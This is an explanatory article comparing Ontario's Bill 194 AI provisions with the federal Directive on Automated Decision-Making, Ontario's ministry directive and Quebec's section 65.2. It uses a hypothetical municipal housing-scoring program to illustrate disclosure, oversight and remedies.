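# Ontario's Bill 194 compared with federal and other Canadian public-sector AI rules

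## What Bill 194 says about AI in Ontario's public sector

Ontario's Bill 194, passed in November 2024, lets the provincial government regulate how public bodies use artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024. Schedule 1 created the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA), which contains the AI provisions. Schedule 2 amended the province's main privacy statute, the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA). Canada has no single law on AI in government. Federal departments follow a Treasury Board directive, people in Quebec have a right concerning automated decisions, and a federal bill aimed at private organizations died in January 2025.

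### Statutes, regulations and directives

A statute is a law that the legislature debates and passes. A regulation is also law, but cabinet or a minister makes it, using only the powers that a statute gives them. Ontario statutes call cabinet the Lieutenant Governor in Council when it acts in this role. A directive is an instruction from senior levels of government to the bodies under them. Officials must follow it, but a member of the public usually cannot go to court just because officials failed to do so.

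The Constitution Act, 1867 assigns municipal institutions, hospitals and education to the provinces, so provinces write the rules for their own public bodies. A federal directive on automated decisions therefore applies only to federal departments, and provincial law governs a city housing office in Ontario.

Regardless of these rules, a person can ask a court for judicial review of a public body's refusal. The court considers whether the process was fair, which mostly means whether the person knew what the decision was based on and had a chance to respond. It also considers whether the decision was reasonable, meaning that the reasoning holds together in light of the facts and the law. The Supreme Court of Canada made reasonableness the usual standard in *Vavilov* (2019). All of this applies whether a human or a program did the work. But review is slow and costs money, and a court that finds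 a fault normally sends the file back for a new decision instead of granting the benefit itself. Rules specific to AI are meant to address problems earlier and at lower cost.

Suppose an Ontario municipality runs a housing benefit program in which software scores applications and a caseworker confirms each refusal before the letter goes out. A refused applicant wants to know what happened and what they can do about it. The answer depends heavily on which government runs the program.

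### The AI provisions of the Act

EDSTA defines AI broadly. Under section 1, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" to produce a result such as a prediction, text, a recommendation or a decision. Cabinet can add other systems by regulation. Housing software that learned from old files which applications to refuse clearly fits the definition. A fixed table that assigns points for income and household size is less clear, because it arguably infers nothing. It doesn't matter whether the public body built the software, bought it, hired a contractor to develop it or uses a publicly available online tool.

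The definition of "public sector entity" is broad too. It covers ministries, provincial agencies, hospitals, universities and every other institution under FIPPA except the legislature. It also covers every institution under FIPPA's municipal counterpart, as well as children's aid societies and school boards.

The duties themselves are in sections 5 and 6. Section 7 sets out what cabinet may fill in by regulation.

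| Provision | Duty on a prescribed body | What the regulations must supply |
|---|---|---|
| s. 5(2) | Give the public information about its use of the AI system | Which information, when and how; any exemptions |
| s. 5(3) | Develop and implement an accountability framework | Form, content, roles, documentation |
| s. 5(4) | Take steps to manage risks | The steps, including reporting and record-keeping |
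| s. 5(5) | Meet requirements on how it uses the system | The requirements, such as use only for specified purposes |
| s. 5(6) | Stay away from prohibited uses | Every prohibition |
| s. 6(2)(a) | Disclose information about the use | Which information, when and how; any exemptions |
| s. 6(2)(b) | Ensure that an individual oversees the use and provides additional information | What oversight consists of; what the individual must provide |

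Section 5 covers bodies that "use or intend to use" an AI system, so its duties could begin before launch, while section 6 covers only actual use. The text does not specify who must receive the section 6 disclosure. Cabinet could require bodies to give it to the person affected, since section 7 lets Cabinet require information about how to make inquiries. Section 8 allows the minister responsible for the Act to set technical standards.

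Section 5 does not by itself impose AI obligations on Ontario hospitals and cities, even though the word "shall" appears in five of its subsections. It applies only to "such public sector entities as may be prescribed", and only when they use AI "in prescribed circumstances". "Prescribed" means named or specified in a regulation. Before anyone has to comply, cabinet would have to name the bodies and the circumstances and supply most of what is in the right-hand column above. Section 6 works the same way. Under section 7, cabinet "may" make these regulations, but it has no obligation to do so and no deadline.

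All of this is nonetheless in force. The bill received royal assent on 25 November 2024, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024), and the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA into force on 29 January 2025. The Act's first two regulations took effect in July 2026, which some secondary accounts wrongly give as the date for the whole Act. Cabinet can therefore already use its powers under the AI sections, and the duties will apply to whomever it names.

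The minister can issue binding directives on cyber security (section 4) and on digital technology used by children (section 11) without a regulation. The AI sections contain no such power, so any AI duty under EDSTA has to come through a regulation.

Four further sections limit what any future AI duty could do for an individual:

- Under section 12, nothing in the Act creates a private-law duty of care. A person cannot found a negligence claim on the Act alone, though any duty that exists on other grounds survives.
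- Under section 13, failure to comply "does not affect the validity" of a decision. A body could break every AI rule that cabinet makes and its refusal letter would still stand, as far as EDSTA goes.
- Under section 14, if EDSTA or its regulations conflict with any other Act or regulation, the other one prevails. For privacy and human rights law this is a safeguard. But the section extends to ordinary regulations as well, so a regulation under some unrelated statute could override an AI rule.
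- Under section 15, directives from the Management Board of Cabinet, the committee that issues instructions to ministries, prevail over directives made under EDSTA. Since there can be no AI directives under EDSTA, this matters mainly for cyber security and children's technology.

Section 13 matters most for the housing applicant. It prevents the applicant from arguing that the refusal is invalid because the city skipped an EDSTA step. The applicant could still seek judicial review, and a court could find the refusal unfair or unreasonable on ordinary grounds if the caseworker approved the score without looking at the application. It is unknown how far a court would consider the facts behind a skipped step on those ordinary grounds, and no court has had reason to decide this because nobody currently owes an AI duty.

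The Act also contains no offence, no fine and no complaint procedure, and it gives no independent regulator the job of enforcing it.

### What the province has regulated

Cabinet has used other parts of the Act. On 23 March 2026 the province filed two regulations, both effective 1 July 2026.

The first, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), deals with cyber security. The province's guidance page, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, lists the bodies it binds: larger categories of hospital, colleges and universities, school boards, and children's aid societies. They must name a cyber security contact, assess their own security every two years and report critical incidents to the province within 72 hours of confirming them. Municipalities are not on the list. The second, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), binds only school boards. They must send a plain-language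 notice when they share a student's personal digital information with a third-party software application. That application could well be an AI product, but the duty applies only when data is shared, so a board that ran its own AI model on student files would not have to send a notice.

The law firm Hicks Morley noted in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that no AI regulation had accompanied those obligations. As of early December 2026, none is known to have been made or proposed since. An OECD analyst (2026) still described the AI part as a definition and a set of regulation-making powers in an entry added to the OECD's database of AI policies on 9 September. On its undated page *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, the Government of Ontario says it will keep consulting while it considers "potential requirements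 for the broader public sector", meaning publicly funded bodies outside the ministries. "Potential" suggests that the province has not decided whether to impose any.

On 30 November 2026, the province released its AI Industrial Strategy. The economic development minister, Vic Fedeli, listed responsible public-sector AI governance and safety as one of its pillars, according to Freeman (2026), in *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*. The economic goals were 115,000 new AI jobs, 500 new firms and 65 percent adoption by businesses, all by 2031, but Freeman reports no target or deadline for the governance pillar. The launch also included more computing capacity for public bodies at a government-owned data centre in Guelph, which *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres* (Casaletto, 2026) describes as a way to keep public-sector data under Ontario's control.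 This measure covers where the data is stored, but not how a housing office may use a score.

The Canadian Shield Institute, which grades such plans for their effect on Canadian sovereignty, gave the strategy 4 out of 10. Its *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026) objects that the province offers trust frameworks, some still to come, but makes no legislative commitment to govern AI systems. For the public sector, that objection is slightly off target because Ontario already has the legislation. Cabinet could use it to bind every city and hospital in the province without another vote in the legislature, and the strategy would need to include a date for doing so.

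### The dispute over leaving the rules to regulation

Lawyers call this kind of law an enabling statute because it gives the government power to make rules but contains few itself. The government presented that as a strength. In the 2024 announcement, reproduced on MPP Ernie Hardeman's page *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online*, Todd McCarthy, then the responsible minister, promised "a strong framework for artificial intelligence governance". The province's current page adds that it will "continue to adapt" as AI evolves.

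There is a decent argument for leaving these duties to regulations. The bill's definition of an AI system covers both a spam filter and a tool that helps decide who gets housing, and it would make little sense to give both the same duties. Regulations can set different duties for each, and cabinet can revise them without a new bill. The technology has also changed since the government tabled Bill 194 in May 2024. AI agents that act on their own inside email and benefits systems are now a practical concern for public bodies, and rules written for the chatbots of 2024 might already need amending.

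The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the province's independent privacy regulator, was the bill's most persistent critic, but its *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) called the deferral of rules "understandable in a rapidly changing environment". The IPC objected to how much the bill deferred. It wanted the statute to contain provisions that don't change from one generation of software to the next, leaving technical detail to regulations. These provisions were a purpose clause with principles for interpreting the Act, a role for an independent overseer, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to consult the public before making regulations. The submission also described the federal government's proposed AI statute as a "cautionary tale" because it had drawn heavy criticism for a similar reliance on later regulations.

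The commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, repeated the core of this to legislators in remarks to the *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*. She also asked for the statute itself to set out "no-go zones" where AI would be prohibited. She said that the University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa, the Ontario Bar Association, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission also believe guardrails belong in the statute. Open North, a non-profit that made its own submission, recalls that the detailed responses "almost uniformly agreed" on the scale of change needed. People who are content with a bill rarely write long submissions about it, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, the group includes the province's privacy regulator and its law reform body.

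The enacted text of EDSTA includes very little of what they asked for. It has no purpose clause, no role for the IPC, no whistleblower protection and no duty to consult. The timing did not help, as the Law Commission's submission to the committee, Law Commission of Ontario (2024), is dated 15 November, ten days before royal assent. The Ontario Bar Association filed *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) three days earlier and looked forward to commenting on the regulations, "where many details will surface". Two years later, there are no AI regulations, and the Act does not guarantee a chance to comment on any that are made.

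The criticism has since shifted from the design to the delay. In April 2026 Christopher Parsons, who directs research and technology at the IPC, called the Act "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). That is accurate for the AI sections but too harsh on the Act as a whole, because the cyber security rules had been filed three weeks before.

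Those cyber security rules are the best evidence on who is right. They arrived within sixteen months of royal assent under the same statute, so an enabling statute can produce binding rules at a reasonable pace when the government wants them. But the argument from adaptability assumes that there are rules to adapt. Waiting for the technology to settle justifies keeping testing standards out of a statute, but the IPC has the stronger argument on who may investigate a complaint, because that doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

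### The joint principles of January 2026

The IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published their *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026 (Lerners, *AI Governance Reimagined*, 2026). Global News reported that the commissioners called the guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government's AI regulations were still in progress. Scassa, in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, also describes the guidance as filling a gap left by the province's delay, and saw "no obvious movement" on drafting the regulations.

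The principles use EDSTA's definition of an AI system and state that these systems should be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, human rights affirming, transparent and accountable. Their specific expectations are more useful to a housing applicant than anything in the Act. Institutions should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to explain how and why it reached an output. People should have at least a right of review if an automated decision process is not high-risk, and should be able to choose a human decision-maker if the process is high-risk and can materially affect their well-being.

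The principles are also voluntary. Institutions are "strongly encouraged" to adopt them, and some have taken notice. Hamilton's police board, for example, cites them in its *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy*. No one can obtain an order against a city merely because it ignored them. The principles call for an independent body with authority to enforce them, but EDSTA gives no one that authority.

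The principles have indirect force. The two commissions state that the principles "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI, and each can rely on some existing law. The IPC can investigate how a public body collects, uses and protects personal information, and Scassa notes that it has already looked into AI-enabled exam proctoring, AI note-taking tools and campus vending machines with face detection. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024) describes the province's Human Rights Code as quasi-constitutional, so other Ontario laws must be consistent with it. A separate body, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, handles individual discrimination claims. A city that ignored the principles would therefore face consequences under these older laws if it also mishandled personal data or discriminated,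 but it might face none if its software were merely opaque and often wrong.

### The housing case in a municipality

The municipality is a public sector entity under section 1 because it is an institution under the municipal privacy statute. The scoring software is an AI system if it does more than add up fixed points, and buying it from a vendor doesn't change that.

Section 5 applies only to prescribed bodies in prescribed circumstances, and neither has been prescribed. As of December 2026, EDSTA therefore does not require the city to tell applicants that software scored them, to assess the risk that the scores are wrong or biased, or to give the caseworker enough time and information to disagree with a score. Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive does not apply to the city, because it binds only ministries and provincial agencies. The applicant can request records,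 take a privacy concern to the IPC, bring a discrimination claim if there are grounds for one, or seek judicial review. All of these options existed before Bill 194, and most work better for someone who already knows that software was involved.

If cabinet prescribed municipalities and benefit decisions, the city would have to publish information about the system and manage its risks as the regulation specified. Section 6 could also require it to disclose the software's role in the refusal and have a person oversee the scoring. Whether the caseworker's confirmation counted as oversight would depend on the wording of the regulation. Cabinet could require a fresh review of each file or allow the caseworker to confirm the result with a click. Even if the city did none of this, the refusal would still stand under section 13, and the applicant would still have to ask a court whether the decision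 was fair and reasonable.

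## The federal and Ontario directives that bind government departments

Federal departments and Ontario ministries already work under binding AI directives, while Ontario's hospitals and cities wait for regulations under EDSTA. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, brought its Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Federal Directive) into effect in April 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025. Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive (the Ontario Directive) took effect on 1 December 2024.

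### Which federal systems the directive covers

The Federal Directive binds about 97 institutions, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that administers the directive. The most important exception is the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of its founding statute. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy's guide to the directive, calls the agency one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat asks departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. An earlier edition of the scope guide (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024) also listed agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, as exclusions, but the 2025 edition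 does not.

Within a covered department, the directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system must be in use on real people, which includes pilots but not laboratory tests. The directive covers only systems that the department developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020.

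The directive applies to software that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. It would therefore cover the housing software if a federal department ran the program. Quebec's rule applies only to decisions based exclusively on automated processing.

The software doesn't have to be AI either, because the test is whether it assists or replaces human judgment. A fixed table of points for income and household size might fall outside EDSTA because it infers nothing. It would probably fall under the Federal Directive if officials had used their own judgment to choose the points, but it would be exempt if a regulation set them and the program only added them up. The Secretariat's guide gives the example of a system that screens out applicants under 18 where a regulation clearly sets that age. Spam filters and software that checks for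 empty fields on a form are also exempt.

### The 2023 and 2025 amendments

The directive requires a review every two years. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies proposed clarifying that the rules also apply to systems that only support a decision. The resulting changes took effect on 25 April 2023. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explained to departments in *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) that the rules now covered internal services such as hiring and security screening. Departments also had to publish their impact assessments and peer review findings before launching a system, and meet stricter requirements on bias testing and explanations.

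The fourth review, which led to the 2025 amendments, focused more on whether departments were following the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister, a senior official one rung below the head of a department, approve each assessment before publication. The same official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent. The current rules require departments to approve their assessments. They also contain a second reporting requirement, which has the same subsection number as the summary had in the draft.

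The review also proposed listing unacceptable uses in a companion directive. Its examples included police action based only on an AI-predicted probability of crime, and decisions made without human oversight on the basis of inferred emotions. These resemble the "no-go zones" that Ontario's privacy commissioner wanted in EDSTA.

The grace period for meeting the amended rules ended on 24 June 2026 for systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025, according to Button.

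### How a department scores its own system

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire that determines how strict the directive's requirements are for a system. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The fourth review increased the number of risk questions from 51 to 65 and mitigation questions from 34 to 41. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) arranged them in 13 sections, from project details to privacy.

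The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, sets out the scoring:

1. The department answers the risk questions. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers the mitigation questions, on safeguards such as audit trails and bias checks, for at most 77 points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 percent of the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
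4. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: I (0 to 25 percent), II (26 to 50), III (51 to 75) or IV (76 to 100).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
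| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

Suppose a federal department buys the housing software and its answers produce 91 risk points. That is 53.8 percent of the maximum, which puts the system at level III. The department also earns 62 mitigation points, just above the 61.6 needed for a 15 percent deduction. The deduction lowers the score to 77.35 points, or 45.8 percent, which moves the system to level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at level III.

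The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is just above a boundary. A system with a raw score of 87 to 99 points drops from level III to level II, and one with 129 to 149 points drops from level IV to level III. A system with 110 points stays at level III however good its safeguards are.

A department could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction, because full marks for everything else would give it 87 percent. The impact and decision areas together carry 60 points, or 35.5 percent of the total, so the worst possible answers in both would only produce a level II on their own. In practice, a system that dangerous would score points elsewhere, for example by using personal information, but the weighting still seems odd for an impact assessment.

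The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On mitigation questions, this denies departments credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but on risk questions, a department that has never looked into a risk can end up with a lower score than one that looked and found it. Departments score themselves, and Button notes that nobody independently verifies the level.

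### What each impact level requires

The level determines which duties in Appendix C of the directive apply. The table below follows the draft in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The final directive numbers some subsections differently, so its wording may also differ in places.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
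|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice | Same as level I | Notice that also points to the published explanation | Same as level III |
| Explanation | General explanation on a public website | Also an individual explanation with any refusal of a benefit or service | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, with the review or a summary published | Same as level II | At least two qualified experts |
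| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* was less strict at the lower levels, requiring no notice at level I and no approval at levels I and II. It already required a human to make the final decision at level III and above.

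Accounts differ on two entries for level II. Button reports that deputy ministers, who head their departments, must personally authorize level II systems as well as level III. The Secretariat's slides for the fourth review list the individual explanation as a duty for levels III and IV only, but the draft table is probably more reliable here because it gives the duty's full text and applies it to level II.

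Under the draft, the most important effect of the housing software's drop from level III to level II is that a human no longer has to make the final decision. The department could remove the caseworker and let the software refuse people by itself. The other changes are smaller. Approval moves down to an assistant deputy minister, unless Button is right. Staff need less technical training, and the department no longer has to point applicants to the published explanation in its notice. It must still have the software peer reviewed and give each person it refuses an individual explanation.

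The deduction is defensible because it gives departments a reason to build in safeguards early, and a well-tested system with good records probably needs less scrutiny from senior management. It is less clear why good paperwork should remove the human decision-maker. An applicant who is wrongly refused housing support loses the same amount of money at level II as at level III, and an audit trail helps only once someone reviews it.

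The peer review is also less independent than the name suggests, because the expert can be a government employee or a contractor whom the department pays, as well as an academic or a researcher at a non-governmental organization. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that reviewers must hold a security clearance or be able to obtain one, which reduces the number of eligible experts.

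### Compliance and enforcement

Departments do publish AIAs. The immigration department released one on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data, on 12 November 2025 for a model that assesses whether students are eligible to extend their permits. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) dates from 17 February and covers its Claim Summary Tool. Both projects can fall under the directive without making a final decision, so the directive's broad scope has had some practical effect. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, written for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye (2024) also found assessments by the employment and transportation agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

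A published assessment can also show how a department guards against its software's mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for Employment Insurance cover a machine-learning model that helps officers focus on the claims that need attention. Staff check a random sample of claims where the model expects no change in benefits. This is sensible because otherwise nobody would notice the claims that the model wrongly passed over.

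None of this shows what share of the systems that need an AIA have one. Working that out would require comparing the published AIAs with a complete list of those systems. The federal AI register, a public list of AI systems in government, is the obvious place to start, but counting its entries without an AIA would give an inexact answer. The count would include AI that plays no part in a decision, which doesn't need an AIA, and miss rules-based systems that aren't AI but may well need one.

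The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. The 2023 directive allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The fourth review proposed deleting that passage only because the parent policy already covered it. Departments can also request an exception from an internal review board. All of these bodies are part of the government that runs the systems, and Button lists the lack of independent enforcement among the directive's limitations. Button sells help with AIAs, so it has little commercial reason to criticize the directive.

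A person affected by a decision cannot expect the Secretariat to overturn it in response to a complaint. The directive requires departments to tell people about any appeal or review their program already offers, and the 2024 draft added that these options should be timely, effective and easy to use. Beyond that, the person can apply for judicial review. The directive helps indirectly, since a refusal letter that identifies the main factors and their weights gives the applicant something specific to challenge. The government must also keep the right to access and test a vendor's software for a court case, so the vendor's trade secrets should not prevent the software from being examined.

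### Ontario's directive for ministries and agencies

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* covers all ministries and provincial agencies. It applies to more uses of AI than the federal directive does, because it covers any use in developing or delivering a policy, program or service, even if no one's benefits depend on it. However, it covers fewer types of system, because they must make inferences from their input, so it might not cover a fixed points table.

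Ministries have to manage AI risk in five steps:

1. State the objective, document the problem that the AI is meant to solve and decide whether using AI is justified.
2. Identify the risks.
3. Assess them and assign a risk level.
4. Choose and apply controls in proportion to that level.
5. Report, monitor and keep the assessment up to date.

Ontario's directive has no public scoring tool and leaves the definitions of the risk levels, and the controls that go with them, to operational policies and guidance. This avoids the federal problem of a single mitigation point deciding whether a human has to be involved. But outsiders have no published standard against which to check a ministry's judgment, and the directive doesn't require ministries to publish their risk assessments. A flawed public score is more useful to someone trying to challenge a decision than a careful but unpublished assessment.

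Ministries must report their AI uses and the associated risks every year to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which is responsible for the directive. They must also work with that ministry to publish a list of AI uses, while provincial agencies publish their own. The directive sets no deadline for the lists and does not specify what an entry should contain, so a compliant list could include little information about any particular system.

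When AI is involved in a decision that directly affects a member of the public, the ministry or agency must disclose this and give people an accessible way to ask about it. The directive adds that this "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". Existing appeals continue to apply. One of the directive's six principles calls for a process for people to raise concerns about AI use, but the detailed requirements only provide for asking questions.

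Ontario also enforces its directive internally. Deputy ministers and agency heads must ensure that their organizations comply, and Management Board receives an annual report on AI risks across the government. Exemptions are harder to get on paper than under the federal directive, because a ministry needs exceptional circumstances, a documented business case and the approval of the ministers on Management Board.

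The directive also calls for a review at least every two years, with the first due by 1 December 2026. An associate deputy minister is responsible for the review and must recommend any changes. The directive does not require the findings to be published, so the public might hear about the review only if it led to an amendment.

### The housing program under each directive

If a federal department ran the housing program with the score worked out above, it would notify the applicant that software assists the decision. The applicant could read the published AIA and at least a summary of the peer review. Under the 2024 draft, the refusal would include the main factors behind the score and an explanation of how officers used it. If the software had misread the applicant's income, they could spot the error and cite it in an appeal.

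The mitigation points would determine whether a caseworker had to look at the file. At level III, the draft requires staff to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, so they could not simply click to confirm each refusal. At level II, the department could skip that review and rely on general quality checks.

If an Ontario ministry ran the program, it would have to assess the software's risks and disclose that AI played a part in the refusal. A city running the same program would not have to disclose this. The applicant could ask the ministry how the program uses AI. The directive's detailed requirements do not include giving the applicant the individual factors behind the score, although one of the principles calls for "meaningful explanations of decisions". The directive also does not expressly require a human to make the final decision. To challenge the refusal,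 the applicant would have to use the program's ordinary appeal, if it had one, or go to court.

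## Quebec's right concerning automated decisions, and how Ontario's privacy law differs

The federal and Ontario directives instruct officials, but Quebec put some of the same duties in a statute, so a person affected by an automated decision can rely on them directly. Law 25, the province's 2021 privacy reform, added section 65.2 to the Access Act, which governs public records and the personal information that public bodies hold. Section 65.2 took effect on 22 September 2023 and, unlike EDSTA's disclosure duty, applies without a regulation naming the bodies it covers. It binds cities as well as ministries, because section 3 of the Act lists municipal bodies among the public bodies covered, according to the copy published by the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's independent privacy regulator.

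### What section 65.2 requires

The official French text on LégisQuébec, the province's legislation site, sets two conditions. The public body must use personal information to reach a decision, and it must base that decision exclusively on automated processing of the information. It then has three duties:

1. It must tell the person that the decision was automated, no later than when it communicates the decision.
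2. If the person asks, it must tell them which personal information it used, the reasons and main factors and parameters that led to the decision, and their right to have the information corrected.
3. It must let the person present observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

Section 65.2 also covers software that isn't AI. It applies to a program that adds up fixed points for income and household size and then sends out refusals, because the program processes personal information automatically. EDSTA and the Federal Directive might not cover such a program.

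The notice can arrive in the same letter as the refusal, so people have no right to object before the decision. They also can't opt out or insist on a human decision-maker, and the section doesn't prohibit any type of automated decision.

Applicants get the explanation only if they request it. Suppose the housing software counted a former partner's salary and recorded an applicant's income as $52,000 instead of $31,000. The applicant could find the error in the list of information used and have it corrected. The reasons and factors matter more when the data is right but the scoring is strange, for example because the software marks people down for moving often. The Act doesn't define "parameters", but the word probably covers things like a cut-off score or the weight of each factor. A list of factors without these details would not tell applicants why they failed.

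Section 65.2 sets no deadline for this explanation. Public bodies generally have 20 days to answer an access request, or 30 with an extension. The Commission d'accès à l'information's *Transparence et vie privée* (2026) reports that ministries took more than 30 days to process 27 percent of access requests in 2024–25. That figure isn't specific to automated decisions, but a similar delay in explaining one could use up much of the time an applicant has to appeal.

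The right to present observations is also weaker than an appeal. The staff member must be able to review the decision, so a call-centre employee who can only read out the file would not be enough. But the section sets no deadline for a response and doesn't require written reasons for upholding the refusal.

### What counts as "exclusively" automated

*Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, an undated Gouvernement du Québec guide for public bodies, gives the most detailed official reading of section 65.2. It treats a decision as exclusively automated if no human intervention has a real effect on it. It also says the decision must affect the person, and gives the refusal of financial aid as an example. Neither condition appears in section 65.2 itself.

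Three versions of the housing program show how much depends on this one word.

In the first case, a caseworker studies each file and decides whether the score makes sense. The refusal is not exclusively automated, even if the caseworker agrees with the software nearly every time, so section 65.2 doesn't require the city to mention the score. The federal Directive would still apply to a federal program run this way.

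In the second case, the system refuses people on its own, so section 65.2 clearly applies. It still applies if a staff member looks at complaints afterwards, because the section itself provides for that kind of review. It should also apply if the software screens out everyone below a cut-off and staff read only the remaining files, since no human considered the people it screened out.

In the third case, a caseworker approves every score within seconds. Read literally, "exclusively" might exclude this case because a person took the last step. Under the government's test, though, the decision counts as exclusively automated because the approval has no real effect. The consultancy Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton (2024) also considers automatic validation insufficient if the person has no real power to decide. This is the better reading, because otherwise any public body could avoid the section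 by having someone click a button. But neither the guide nor the consultancy's advice binds a court, and no known decision by the Commission or a court has settled the point.

Proving it would also be difficult. A caseworker who confirms 300 refusals in an hour spends 12 seconds on each, which is barely enough time to open the file. That is better evidence than a high rate of agreement, because a careful caseworker would also agree with accurate software most of the time. Other useful evidence includes whether the caseworker could see the underlying information, had the authority to depart from the score and had ever done so. Only the city has this evidence. The city also decides first whether section 65.2 applies, and if it wrongly decides that the section does not, the applicant receives no notice and has little reason to ask.

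The rule has another odd result if the city replaces the 12-second approval with a proper review. Its decisions should improve, but applicants lose their right to learn the factors behind a score that may still have weighed heavily. A broader trigger would preserve that right, but it would also produce many more notices and explanations, some of them about software that barely affected the outcome.

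A separate duty in section 65.0.1 might cover some of these cases. It applies to anyone who uses technology that can profile a person to collect personal information from them, and they must tell the person about the technology beforehand. Profiling includes assessing a person's economic situation. If the city's online application form is part of the scoring system, the duty could apply no matter how much work the caseworker does. It is less likely to apply if applicants fill in a paper form and staff type the answers into the software later. The notice doesn't come with a right to reasons.

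The 2026 report of the Commission d'accès à l'information made 74 recommendations, and none of those on personal information would change the word "exclusively". The Commission recommends an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems that make automated decisions about people. It also recommends that the province set out in law what public bodies must publish about each AI system they use or plan to use, and that it keep a central register of algorithms. The register would probably do more for applicants in the third version of the program, because they could find out about the software without relying on the city's view of its own process. The Commission said a parliamentary committee will study the report and hear from interested people and groups.

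In the report, the Commission also doubts that individual control protects people enough when organizations have so much more power and information. It adds that procedural rules sometimes let organizations continue risky practices as long as they follow the procedure. Section 65.2 is open to both criticisms. A city could send every notice on time, answer every request and still run a scoring system that is wrong about one applicant in ten.

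### Penalties and orders against Quebec public bodies

The Commission can investigate a public body, demand documents and issue binding orders. A body can contest an order before the Court of Québec but must normally comply in the meantime. Some of the other remedies below require a prosecution or a separate court case.

| Remedy | When it is available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission order (s. 128) | After an investigation of a file of personal information, once the body has had a chance to respond | The body must correct information, stop an unlawful use or take other steps to comply |
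| Fine (s. 158) | For offences such as unlawful use of personal information or obstructing access to it | $3,000 to $30,000 for an organization |
| Higher fine (s. 159) | For offences such as disobeying a Commission order | $15,000 to $150,000 for an organization |
| Annulment (s. 166) | When a decision harms a person who has no other recourse, and rests on inaccurate or unlawfully handled information | The Superior Court declares the decision void |
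| Punitive damages (s. 167) | When a body causes harm by infringing a privacy right intentionally or through gross fault | At least $1,000 |

None of the listed offences mentions section 65.2. A prosecutor could argue that a city that hid the automation had used personal information unlawfully, or that a city that refused to disclose the factors had obstructed access to information. But a good-faith error or omission is not an offence, so a city that honestly misread "exclusively" would have a defence. It would be more reliable for the Commission to order the city to comply, then prosecute if it doesn't.

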